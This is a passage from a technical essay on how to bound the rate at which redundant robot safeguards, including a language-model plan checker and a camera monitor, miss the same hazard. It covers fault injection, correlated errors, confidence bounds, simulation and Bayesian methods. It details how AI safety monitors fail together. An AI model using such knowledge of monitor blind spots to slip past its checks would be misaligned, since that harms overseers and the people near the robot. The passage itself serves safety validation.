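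For A and B, a crash of the whole processor is probably a more important shared cause than a flipped bit. A flipped bit will usually corrupt only one model's calculation, but a crash stops both models. Whether the crash causes a joint miss depends on how the arm is wired. If the arm needs continuing approval from the safeguards, it stops when their output stops, but if it moves until it receives a stop signal, it keeps moving. The team can test this by cutting the processor's power during a staged demand.

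### Realism and unlisted causes

The main criticism of fault injection is that artificial faults may not resemble real ones. The position of a smear, for example, can change the result. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) added artificial dirt to camera images from 688 driving scenes, either over the road user that the car had to avoid or at the same height on the far side of the image. When the dirt hid the road user, one driving model, AutoVLA, kept its speed or sped up, and planned more collisions. Its plans did not change when the dirt was on the far side.

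A test that placed smears at random would average these two cases and understate the danger of a badly placed smear. The kitchen team should therefore put some smears directly over the tray. Guo and Song also found that hiding the hazard raised the collision rate in real night recordings, which is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to clear daytime images. They tested driving models one at a time, so they didn't measure joint failure either.

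Tests on a real robot can show which simulated effects to trust. Suh and colleagues tested a real arm on putting a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, five with a frozen scene camera and none with a faulty wrist camera, broadly as in simulation. In simulation, freezing a camera also consistently pushed the joints closer to the limits of their range, but on the real arm it didn't. The kitchen team shouldn't assume that a simulated J for arm movements carries over to the real robot.

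Field records can fix some of these problems. Photographs from dirty cameras can replace artificial smears, and maintenance logs can supply better estimates of f. The logs must include faults that caused no accident, because a list of accidents can't show how often a lens was dirty.

Incident records, however, rarely contain enough detail to fill in the test plan. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between humans and robots, of which over 60% involved a robot activating unexpectedly. That describes what the robot did, but to use an incident in the plan, a team would also need to know the part that failed and each safeguard's decision.

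The other serious objection is that a team can inject only the faults it has thought of. Investigating real joint misses can reduce this problem. Suppose a fleet of kitchen robots has 12 joint misses and investigators match nine of them to listed causes. R then accounts for roughly a quarter of the total, and the three unmatched incidents may suggest new rows.

But the list of causes will omit any that haven't yet produced an incident. Functional safety engineers often use a beta factor to summarise unlisted causes, but no field data exist to set one for learned safeguards. Each model update makes the problem harder, because the new version may miss hazards that the old one caught.

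## How many tests does it take to bound a rare joint failure?

Suppose the kitchen team stages 1,000 hazardous demands, and A and B never miss the same one. The joint miss rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not occur in 1,000 attempts. The team can calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the highest joint miss rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

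### Zero joint misses

If the joint miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no joint miss in n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. After 1,000 clean demands (those without a joint miss), the bound is 0.30%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the first three counts below. The last column assumes each demand takes five minutes to stage.

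| Joint miss rate to rule out | Clean demands needed | Staging time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

The bound also depends on the confidence level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that an example in ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence. That standard covers road-vehicle hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. At 67% confidence, 1,000 demands without a joint failure give a bound of 0.11%. At 99% confidence, the same results give 0.46%.

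A bound of 0.30% means that a pair of safeguards with a joint miss rate of 0.30% or worse would pass this test, 1,000 demands without a joint miss, at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.30%. A pair with a true rate of 0.1%, a third of the bound, would pass only 37% of the time.

### When the test finds a joint miss

If the team sees k joint misses, the exact binomial bound is the value of p at which k or fewer would occur 5% of the time:

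Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i demands out of n. With k = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. For 1,000 demands, the bounds are:

| Joint misses | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

The "plus or minus" formula based on a bell curve is unsuitable here because it gives a margin of error of zero when there are no joint misses, however few tests the team ran. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends exact intervals or the similar Wilson interval when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

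The team also has to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose it plans 1,000 demands, sees one joint miss, and runs another 600 because a test of 1,600 demands with one joint miss would support a bound of 0.30%. If the team allows itself this extension, a pair with a true rate of 0.30% passes about 7% of the time instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues say that a failed test of this kind has to start again, after changes to the system if the failure was serious enough. Sequential tests let a team check results as they arrive, but they need their own stopping limits, also set in advance.

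### From demands to hours

Safety targets are often stated per hour. Multiplying the joint miss rate per demand by the number of hazardous demands per hour gives an hourly rate. If the kitchen robot works 1,000 hours a year and meets 100 hazardous demands, it meets 0.1 per hour. A bound of 0.30% per demand then becomes 0.0003 joint misses per hour, or one every 3,300 working hours. In a busy restaurant with ten times as many hazardous demands per hour, the same bound would be one every 330 hours.

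*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a similar split for trains, between the number of people expected on the tracks over a given number of operating hours and the share of them the system has to recognise.

The demand rate is usually an estimate too, so the result should include its uncertainty. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) show how to do this in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. In their example, a car meets fewer than one stationary object per 100 km and fails to brake for fewer than one in 1,000, so it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. The probability that either bound is wrong is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong.

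For 95% confidence overall, the kitchen team can therefore use 97.5% confidence for both the demand rate and the joint miss rate. If it counted 100 hazardous demands in 1,000 hours, the upper bound on the demand rate is 0.122 per hour, assuming that demands arrive independently. The bound on the joint miss rate rises to 0.37%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.00045 joint misses per hour, 50% higher than the team would get by treating the demand rate as known.

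### Testing the safeguards separately

If the misses of safeguards A and B were independent, testing each one alone would bound their joint miss rate with far fewer tests. Suppose engineers improve A and B until each misses fewer than 1% of demands. Showing this at 97.5% confidence for each safeguard takes 368 clean demands per safeguard, or 736 in total. Under independence, the joint miss rate would then be below 0.01%. Testing A and B together to show that directly takes about 30,000 clean demands.

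Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much redundancy could reduce the testing needed to show that a self-driving car's perception system is safer than a human driver. In their best case, a direct test required 1.5 trillion labelled camera images. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. With two independent perception systems, either of which could detect a road user, the requirement fell by a factor of 28,712 to 52 million images. With three, it fell to 1.5 million.

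Nearly all of that saving depends on independence. For two systems with the same small miss rate p, the formula that links phi to the joint miss rate simplifies to about

φp + p².

If φ is much larger than p, the first term dominates, so the second system reduces the miss rate only by a factor of about 1/φ. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits this reduction to a factor of about 100. After corrections for testing two systems on separate data, Gottschalk and colleagues still needed 37 billion images.

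They then measured the correlation between small neural networks that classified images:

| Task | What differed between the networks | Correlation between errors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | Random starting weights, architecture or neither | 0.71 | 91% |
| Handwritten letters | Training images | 0.57–0.58 | 90% |
| Small photographs | Random starting weights, architecture or neither | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
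| Small photographs | Training images | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |
| Three-dimensional digits | Viewing angle | About 0.25 | 75% |

Changing the architecture made little difference, but using different training images helped somewhat. The researchers also penalised networks during training for making the same errors. A moderate penalty slightly improved the pair's combined accuracy, but a penalty strong enough to push the correlation below 0.3 cut average accuracy on the letters from 91% to about 72%.

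Different viewing angles were the best imitation of different sensors, and they produced the lowest correlation without any penalty. Even so, all five networks were wrong together on about 3% of digits. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 0.1%, the product of their separate error rates.

These were simple networks, and Gottschalk and colleagues called the results preliminary. The correlations are a poor guide to current scene monitors. However, the nine language-model judges that Kohli tested on text in 2026 still had an average phi of 0.39. If A and B each missed 1% of demands and had a correlation of 0.25, they would both miss 0.26% of demands, 26 times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

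To rely on the product of two miss rates, a team has to show that the correlation φ is no larger than about p. The more lasting result from Gottschalk and colleagues is that this takes roughly as many paired tests as measuring the joint miss rate directly. For a target of 0.01%, their formula gives about 27,000 tests, even if the true correlation is zero. The formula is approximate for rare misses, but Yang later ran into the same shortage of data when trying to show that rules and AI judges fail independently.

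Later work mostly no longer assumes independence by default. *R-BED* uses the Boole–Fréchet limits unless a team has demonstrated independence. With those limits, separate tests can show only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the better safeguard's miss rate, so bounding the joint rate at 0.01% would take about 30,000 demands without a miss for that safeguard alone.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including redundancy, and found none that could replace it entirely. They would accept a redundancy argument only after an analysis showed that the channels were independent or the statistics accounted for their dependence. They doubted that a fully independent second channel is usually economical for something as complex as automatic emergency braking.

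*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, to estimate a large system from several smaller data sets. Variables that depend directly on each other must still appear in the same data set. If A's misses affect how likely B is to miss, the team needs records of both on the same demands.

### Testing B on A's misses

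The joint miss rate is A's miss rate multiplied by B's miss rate on the demands that A misses, so the team can estimate the two rates separately and test B only on those demands. Vaicenavicius and colleagues used the same kind of split for stationary objects and failures to brake, and ISO 21448 now includes it. Here, A's miss takes the place of the stationary object.

The split gains nothing if the team applies it to tests it has already run. Suppose A missed 50 of the original 1,000 demands and B caught all 50. At 97.5% confidence each, A's miss rate is below 6.5% and B's miss rate on A's misses is below 7.1%. The product of these bounds is 0.47%, which is worse than the 0.30% from counting joint misses directly, because the split adds a second uncertain estimate without adding data.

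The gain comes from running A on many more cases than B. A reads only text, so a computer can replay 100,000 saved hazardous demands through it without moving an arm. Suppose A misses 5,000 of them, the team stages a random 1,000 of those misses for B, and B misses none. Then, with 95% confidence overall, A's miss rate is below 5.14% and B's miss rate on A's misses is below 0.37%, so the joint miss rate, which is their product, is below about 0.019%. A direct test would need about 15,800 demands with no joint miss to reach the same bound.

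The team can lower the bound by dividing the 5% chance of error unequally. It already knows A's rate precisely, so it could allow 0.5% for A and 4.5% for B. The bound is then 0.016%, provided the team chose the division before seeing the results.

However, zero misses in 1,000 would be a remarkable result for B. If B misses 5% of all demands and its misses are independent of A's, it should miss about 50 of the 1,000. Conditional testing is still useful then:

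| B's misses among 1,000 of A's misses | Estimated joint miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.019% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.029% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

In the last row, B misses 20% of what A misses. At that rate, a direct test of 1,000 demands would produce about ten joint misses, which would give an upper bound of 1.7% instead of 1.2%.

If B could also run accurately on recordings, the team should test it on all 5,000 of A's misses. A caught the other 95,000 demands, so none of those can be joint misses, and the test would be equivalent to testing both safeguards on all 100,000. If B missed none of the 5,000, the upper bound on the joint failure rate would be 0.003%.

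These figures depend on three conditions. The first is faithful replay. A has to receive the text it would have received in the kitchen, including any errors in object names, and B has to see what its camera would have shown as the arm carried out the plan. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a related shortcut for emergency braking, running the current software on data recorded by an earlier system. They would accept it only with evidence that the old and new data produce the same distribution of triggering events, and they leave open how to provide that evidence.

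The second is random sampling. Engineers might leave out demands that are awkward to stage, such as those with hot oil. If these make up 10% of A's misses and B misses all of them, they would add 0.5 percentage points to the joint miss rate, about 26 times the bound of 0.019%.

Finally, the operational profile has to stay the same. If A misses 10% of demands in a new type of kitchen instead of 5%, the joint miss rate doubles even if B still catches the same share of A's misses. At 100 hazardous demands per robot each year, collecting 100,000 cases takes a year's records from 1,000 robots, and someone has to identify the hazards that neither safeguard noticed.

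### Repeated scenes and identical robots

All of these bounds assume the demands are independent. Suppose the team arranges 50 kitchen scenes and runs each one 20 times. That makes 1,000 runs, but if B recognises the tray in a given scene once, it will probably do so again, so the other 19 runs of that scene reveal little about scenes the team didn't build.

A rough correction divides the number of runs by

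1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of runs per scene and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scene. The result is the effective number of independent demands.

| r | Effective number of demands | Bound with no joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.87% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

If r is 0.1, more runs of the same 50 scenes can never bring the bound below 0.6%, so the team should build new scenes instead. It is also hard to estimate r, because a test with no joint misses gives no information about whether they cluster. How much A's own misses cluster by scene gives some indication. For language models, r can be high. Alotaibi and Ahmed's correlation of 0.62 between repeated attacks on an unprotected model would make the 1,000 runs equivalent to about 78 independent ones.

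The range of plausible effective sample sizes can be very wide. Tunctürk and colleagues put theirs between 9, the number of substances, and 267, the number of usable runs, for their chemical lookup experiment. GPT-5-mini never failed in its 90 runs. The upper bound on its failure rate on similar substances is 3.3% if those runs count as 90 independent tests, but 28% if they count as nine.

*Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as other ways robot tests can be linked. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, lets each job start from whatever state the previous one left, so it recommends treating a whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs. It also warns that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable with few runs. In the kitchen, a pan left in the wrong place could cause several joint misses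 in a row.

The right unit to count depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. Likewise, a claim about new buildings depends on the number of buildings. A hundred identical robots in one building share its lighting, layout and staff, as well as their software. If joint misses depended entirely on the building, finding none across all 100 robots would count as a single observation, and the upper bound on the joint miss rate would be 95%.

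Small differences in layout can affect a robot's performance. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four robot control models on moving objects between bins. Placing the camera and a bin on opposite sides instead of the same side changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points. Because the many placements within an episode shared the same starting arrangement and visual conditions, Arkhangelskiy calculated uncertainty by episode rather than by placement.

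### Sample sizes in robotics today

Robot evaluations usually include far fewer trials than these bounds require. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on real robots from 2023 to 2025 and found that 10 to 20 attempts per condition was typical. None reported confidence intervals. *PhAIL* itself used about 35 episodes for each combination of model and object.

More recent work sometimes reports uncertainty, but the samples are still small. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) used 30 attempts per task. On one task, its method succeeded 25 times (83%), with a 95% interval from 66% to 93%. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts with each robot controller.

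Those studies measured whether robots completed tasks, not whether safeguards missed hazards. If every attempt had instead been an independent hazardous demand without a joint miss, the bounds would be:

| Clean demands | 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 35 | 8.2% |

Sentinel's chair test is in the first row because at least one of its two detectors caught each of the ten failed attempts. A test that small would be no use for A and B. If the team already knows that A misses 5% of demands, the joint miss rate can't be higher than 5%, and a direct test needs 59 demands without a joint miss before its bound drops below that.

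## What evidence can supplement a small number of robot tests?

A team that can stage only a few hundred hazardous demands can't show directly that A and B miss together on fewer than 0.1% of them. It can supplement those tests with simulations, arguments about the design, and records from robots already at work. Simulation evidence depends on the simulator resembling the kitchen in the ways that matter to A and B. A design argument depends on the team being able to justify some belief it held before testing, and field records depend on someone noticing the failures.

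### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Suppose heavy steam is present in 1% of hazardous demands. A and B miss together on 2% of demands in steam and never in clear air, so their joint miss rate is 0.02%. In 10,000 ordinary simulated demands, we would expect only two joint misses, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Importance sampling simulates the rare condition more often than it occurs, then weights the results to correct for this. If the team puts steam in half of the 10,000 demands, it should see about 100 joint misses. Steam is now 50 times as common as in real kitchens, so each of these joint misses counts as one-fiftieth of a miss. The weighted total is two, which again gives 0.02%, but the standard error falls from about 71% of the estimate to 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 500,000 demands to be that precise.

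The weights can also make the estimate worse. Clear air is about half as common in the tests as in reality, so one joint miss there would count as 1.98 misses and nearly double the estimate. The method therefore works best when the team already knows which conditions cause joint misses. The team still has to get the 1% figure from real kitchens, as it does with injected faults.

Importance splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. The simulator gives each run a score that rises as the run gets closer to failure. When a run reaches a set score level, the team copies it and continues each copy with different random events. Suppose there are three levels, a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next level, and a fifth of the runs continued from the last level end in a joint miss. The probability of a joint miss is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. With 1,000 runs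 at each stage, the estimate takes 4,000 runs. *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) multiplies stage probabilities in the same way to estimate rare events in molecules.

A poor score can lead the search away from the failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports that some automatic ways of choosing a score are ineffective when the failure is rare because of its timing. Its example is an alarm that breaks after the inspection that would have found the fault, but before the emergency. In the kitchen, a score based on steam thickness would not lead the search towards a camera that freezes just before the arm moves.

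### Correcting the simulator's bias

Neither method helps if the simulator itself is wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues address this problem in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They run some trials both in reality and in simulation, and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulations:

corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result).

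Suppose B misses 8% of 10,000 simulated demands. In 100 paired trials, it misses eight in simulation and five in reality. Its miss rate in these trials is 3 percentage points lower in reality, so subtracting 3 points from the 8% gives a corrected miss rate of 5%.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They measured how well two policies (programs that choose the robot's actions) did the task, but they didn't test safeguards. One policy had learned a single task, and the other was π0, a general-purpose vision-language-action model.

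| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the single-task policy, 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones narrowed the 90% confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. More simulations can't narrow the interval indefinitely, because the correction still depends on the 60 real objects. With π0, the benefit levelled off within 5,000 simulations, although the researchers ran up to 50,000.

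This saving helps when estimating frequent failures, but it does little to rule out rare ones. If 100 paired trials produce no joint miss in either setting, real joint misses that the simulator doesn't reproduce could still occur on up to about 3% of demands. The 100 real trials alone would give the same bound.

### Joint misses in simulated images

Simulated images can hide joint misses. A simulator may leave out steam and glare, or show a glass lid too clearly. Badithela and colleagues adjusted their simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. That is reasonable when the goal is to match a working policy, but in a safeguard test it could remove the glare that causes misses. If the team also gives A the simulator's correct object labels instead of the perception model's predictions, the test leaves out one of the main ways that A and B can fail together.

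Simulated images can also create joint misses, for instance if neither safeguard recognises the simulator's version of plastic. To find out which effect is larger, the team could stage 400 hazardous scenes and rebuild each one in the simulator. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Joint miss in reality | No joint miss in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss in simulation | 3 | 9 |
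| No joint miss in simulation | 5 | 383 |

The simulator reproduced only three of the eight real joint misses and produced nine that didn't happen in reality, even though the overall rates were similar (3% in simulation and 2% in reality). Using it to correct the estimate would make the result less precise than using the 400 real tests alone. For rare misses, this kind of correction helps only if the simulator reproduces more real joint misses than it adds false ones.

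More realistic images may help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction but reconstructs scenes from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting. The reconstructed scenes should have realistic surfaces, but they won't include steam unless the photographs did.

### Why testing alone isn't enough

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why tests can't demonstrate very low failure rates. Suppose software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer started with no opinion about its reliability. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

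t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of failing in the next 1,000. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, the software would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without one.

A kitchen robot doesn't have to be that reliable. A thousand robots that each work 1,000 hours in a year also accumulate a million hours, but only after people have started to rely on them.

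Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence would improve confidence, but not dramatically. A good track record adds only a limited amount. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last five safeguards all met their target would therefore have an 86% chance with the sixth. Building two different versions also helps, but measuring how often they fail together requires the same impractical amount of testing.

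### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only a few beliefs they can defend about the joint miss rate, then use the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic answer. This helps because few engineers could defend a complete prior, which would assign a probability to every possible value of the rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a general solution to this worst-case problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

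Suppose the kitchen team is 90% confident, before testing, that the joint miss rate is at most 0.1%. It then runs 1,000 demands without a joint miss and wants to know the chance of getting through the next 100 without one. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the belief at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% at about 0.2%. A much higher rate would make a joint miss in the next 100 demands more likely, but 1,000 demands without one would have made that rate very unlikely.

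With this prior, the chance of no joint miss in the next 100 demands is 90.1% after the clean test. Without the test, the least favourable prior would put the other 10% of its probability on certain failure, and the chance would be only 81%. More clean tests could not raise the chance above 90.5%, because the team's stated belief allows the true rate to be 0.1% or just above it. If every possible rate is that close to 0.1%, the team learns almost nothing from clean tests.

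If the team had also been 50% confident that the rate was at most 0.01%, the same 1,000 tests would give 96.5% confidence. This extra belief raises the final confidence more than any number of tests could. But the belief would be hard to defend for learned safeguards, since pairs of language-model judges in Yang's study of software agents jointly missed about 1% to 9% of dangerous actions.

Salako and Muhammad also caution that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another. Their solution assumes independent tests, and they note that even small departures from independence can matter. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives least favourable priors for tests that may not be independent.

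### A safeguard that may be perfect

There is one important case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a redundant pair in which one channel is complex and the other is so simple that it may be perfect. Perfect here means that it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. If p is the complex channel's probability of failure on a demand, and q is the probability that the simple channel is *not* perfect, then

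P(both fail) ≤ p × q.

Both channels can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. The proof cautiously assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect depends on its design, so it is the same on every demand. Once p and q are known, learning that the simple channel's design is flawed doesn't change the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

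In the kitchen, the speed-and-force limiter, C, is a good candidate for the simple channel. Suppose B misses 5% of demands in which the arm swings too fast, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that C is imperfect. The joint miss rate on those demands is then at most 0.05%.

This is an average over the engineers' uncertainty, not a prediction of how often each robot will fail. If C has a design flaw, every robot with the same limiter has it. There is a 99% chance that B and C never miss together, and a 1% chance that they miss together on up to 5% of these demands across the whole fleet.

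The engineers' doubts about B and C may also be related, for example if both depend on the same understanding of what is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding an allowance for such shared causes. In their example, p is 0.001, q is 0.01 and the allowance is 0.00001, which gives a total of about 0.00002. They acknowledge that nobody has experience in estimating q.

They also describe an incident that shows why the allowance is needed. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one in control could no longer send commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. A robot could have the same weakness if its software ignored C whenever B appeared to be working.

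This result is of little use for a learned checker, because one observed miss proves that a safeguard isn't perfect. A is known to miss 5% of demands, so its q is 1, and multiplying by 1 doesn't reduce the bound. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls it reasonable to keep learned components out of the guards that check a system, because such components could make the guards' behaviour unverifiable.

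Even for a simple limiter, clean tests may not be enough. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, note that under the least favourable prior, even infinitely many clean tests wouldn't increase confidence that a channel is perfect. A channel with a tiny failure rate would probably pass the same tests. They therefore require only that the simple channel's failure probability is probably below some small number ε. If q is the chance that it isn't, the bound becomes

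P(both fail) ≤ ε(1 − q) + pq.

With ε at 0.01%, the bound for B and C rises only from 0.05% to 0.06%. This version still doesn't help with A, whose miss rate is 500 times ε.

### Learned outputs in the verified layer

The argument for C also fails if C starts to depend on a learned component. Bansal and colleagues examine this problem in Synergistic Simplex, a design for self-driving cars that builds on their earlier system. In the earlier system, a conventional lidar detector triggers braking if the car's learned software misses an obstacle. Engineers can prove that the detector will find any stationary obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. But the detector has no lane information, so it also triggers braking for harmless objects beside the car's path.

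Synergistic Simplex lets the verified layer use the learned software's estimate of the lanes. In simulation, with an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car completed its route in seven of ten runs with this estimate and one of ten without it. It had no collisions in either case.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee survives if the obstacle detector is the only part that fails. It doesn't cover simultaneous failures of lane and obstacle detection. Suppose a lane error alone causes an unsafe action 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane error misleads the verified layer 90% of the time. When both detectors fail, the chance of an unsafe action is:

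| Design | Chance of an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 92% |
| Verified layer that ignores the lane estimate | 20% |
| Verified layer that uses the lane estimate | 85% |

The percentages are illustrative, but the formulas are from the paper. The paper assumes that lane detection is correct and that no sensor fails, which leaves out the common causes that matter most here. In the test, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar.

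The design prohibits the verified layer from using anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on, such as an earlier processing step. Otherwise, a fault in a shared component could disable both the detector and its backup.

The same mistake would be easy to make in the kitchen. Suppose engineers let C raise the arm's speed limit whenever B sees nobody nearby. If B then overlooks a child, C allows the arm to move too fast. C no longer protects against B's mistakes, so multiplying p by q isn't valid. It would be better to give C a fixed maximum speed that B can lower but never raise. An error by B could still slow the arm unnecessarily, but it couldn't remove C's protection.

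### Shadow verdicts and near misses

Once robots are in use, the team can collect shadow verdicts, which are decisions that a safeguard records without affecting the robot. For example, a new version of A could judge every plan alongside the current version.

Testers should record each verdict before anything else acts on it, as Samani and Atkeson recommend in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026). They cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange blocks. 40 of its 100 initial plans were valid, and 88 were valid after a conventional checker sent the invalid ones back for revision. A log of only the final plans would have made GPT-4 look more than twice as reliable as it was. When GPT-4 checked plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

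Shadow verdicts reveal hazards that only one safeguard caught, because the two disagree. A joint miss produces no disagreement. One tempting solution is to estimate the number of joint misses from the other counts:

joint misses ≈ (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both.

This formula works only if the safeguards miss independently. In the earlier ablation example with 1,000 demands, only A caught 40, only B caught 40, and both caught 910. The formula estimates 1.8 joint misses, but the actual number was 10.

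The team therefore needs another source of information about hazards. A heat sensor, a smoke alarm, a sudden force on the gripper or a person pressing the stop button could flag an event for review. If someone stops the arm just before the tray touches the hot ring, the team should record a joint miss even though nobody was hurt. The consistency detector that Agia describes could flag other runs, and it doesn't need failures as training examples. But an event that triggers none of these signals will go unrecorded, so the field count is only a minimum.

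### New kitchens and new models

When the operational profile changes, the team may be able to update its estimate without repeating every test. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate a system's failure rate by multiplying the failure rate for each type of demand by how often that type occurs, then adding the results. In the earlier example of shared difficulty, A and B missed the same demand in 0.01% of easy cases and 16.81% of hard ones. With 10% hard demands, the joint miss rate was 1.69%. In a steamier restaurant where 20% are hard, that rate would be 3.37%.

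This assumes that the restaurant's hard demands are no harder than the ones in the tests. The team also has to be able to recognise each type of demand in use, which is easy if the types are defined by humidity but not if one is defined as "hard for B". Uncertainty about the mix of types also makes the estimate less precise. In the chemical lookup system, letting the share of easy substances vary from 5% to 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, widened the estimated range for the majority vote's failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

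A new model version is a bigger problem because the failure rates themselves may change. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system.

Samani and Atkeson suggest methods that give old results less weight, which helps a system detect when a model has changed. But this also makes rare failures harder to rule out. If the weight of each result falls by 1% with every new demand, the whole history counts as only about 100 demands. Even with no joint misses, the upper bound on their rate would stay near 3%.

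Replaying saved demands is a better way to check an update to A. Suppose the team has 100,000 hazardous demands on file, and the new version misses 200 that the old one caught. Even if B misses all 200, the joint miss rate across the saved demands would rise by at most 0.2 percentage points. The team can then stage those 200 demands for B to find out how many it also misses. The team still has to look for new hazards, because the file contains only hazards someone has already noticed.
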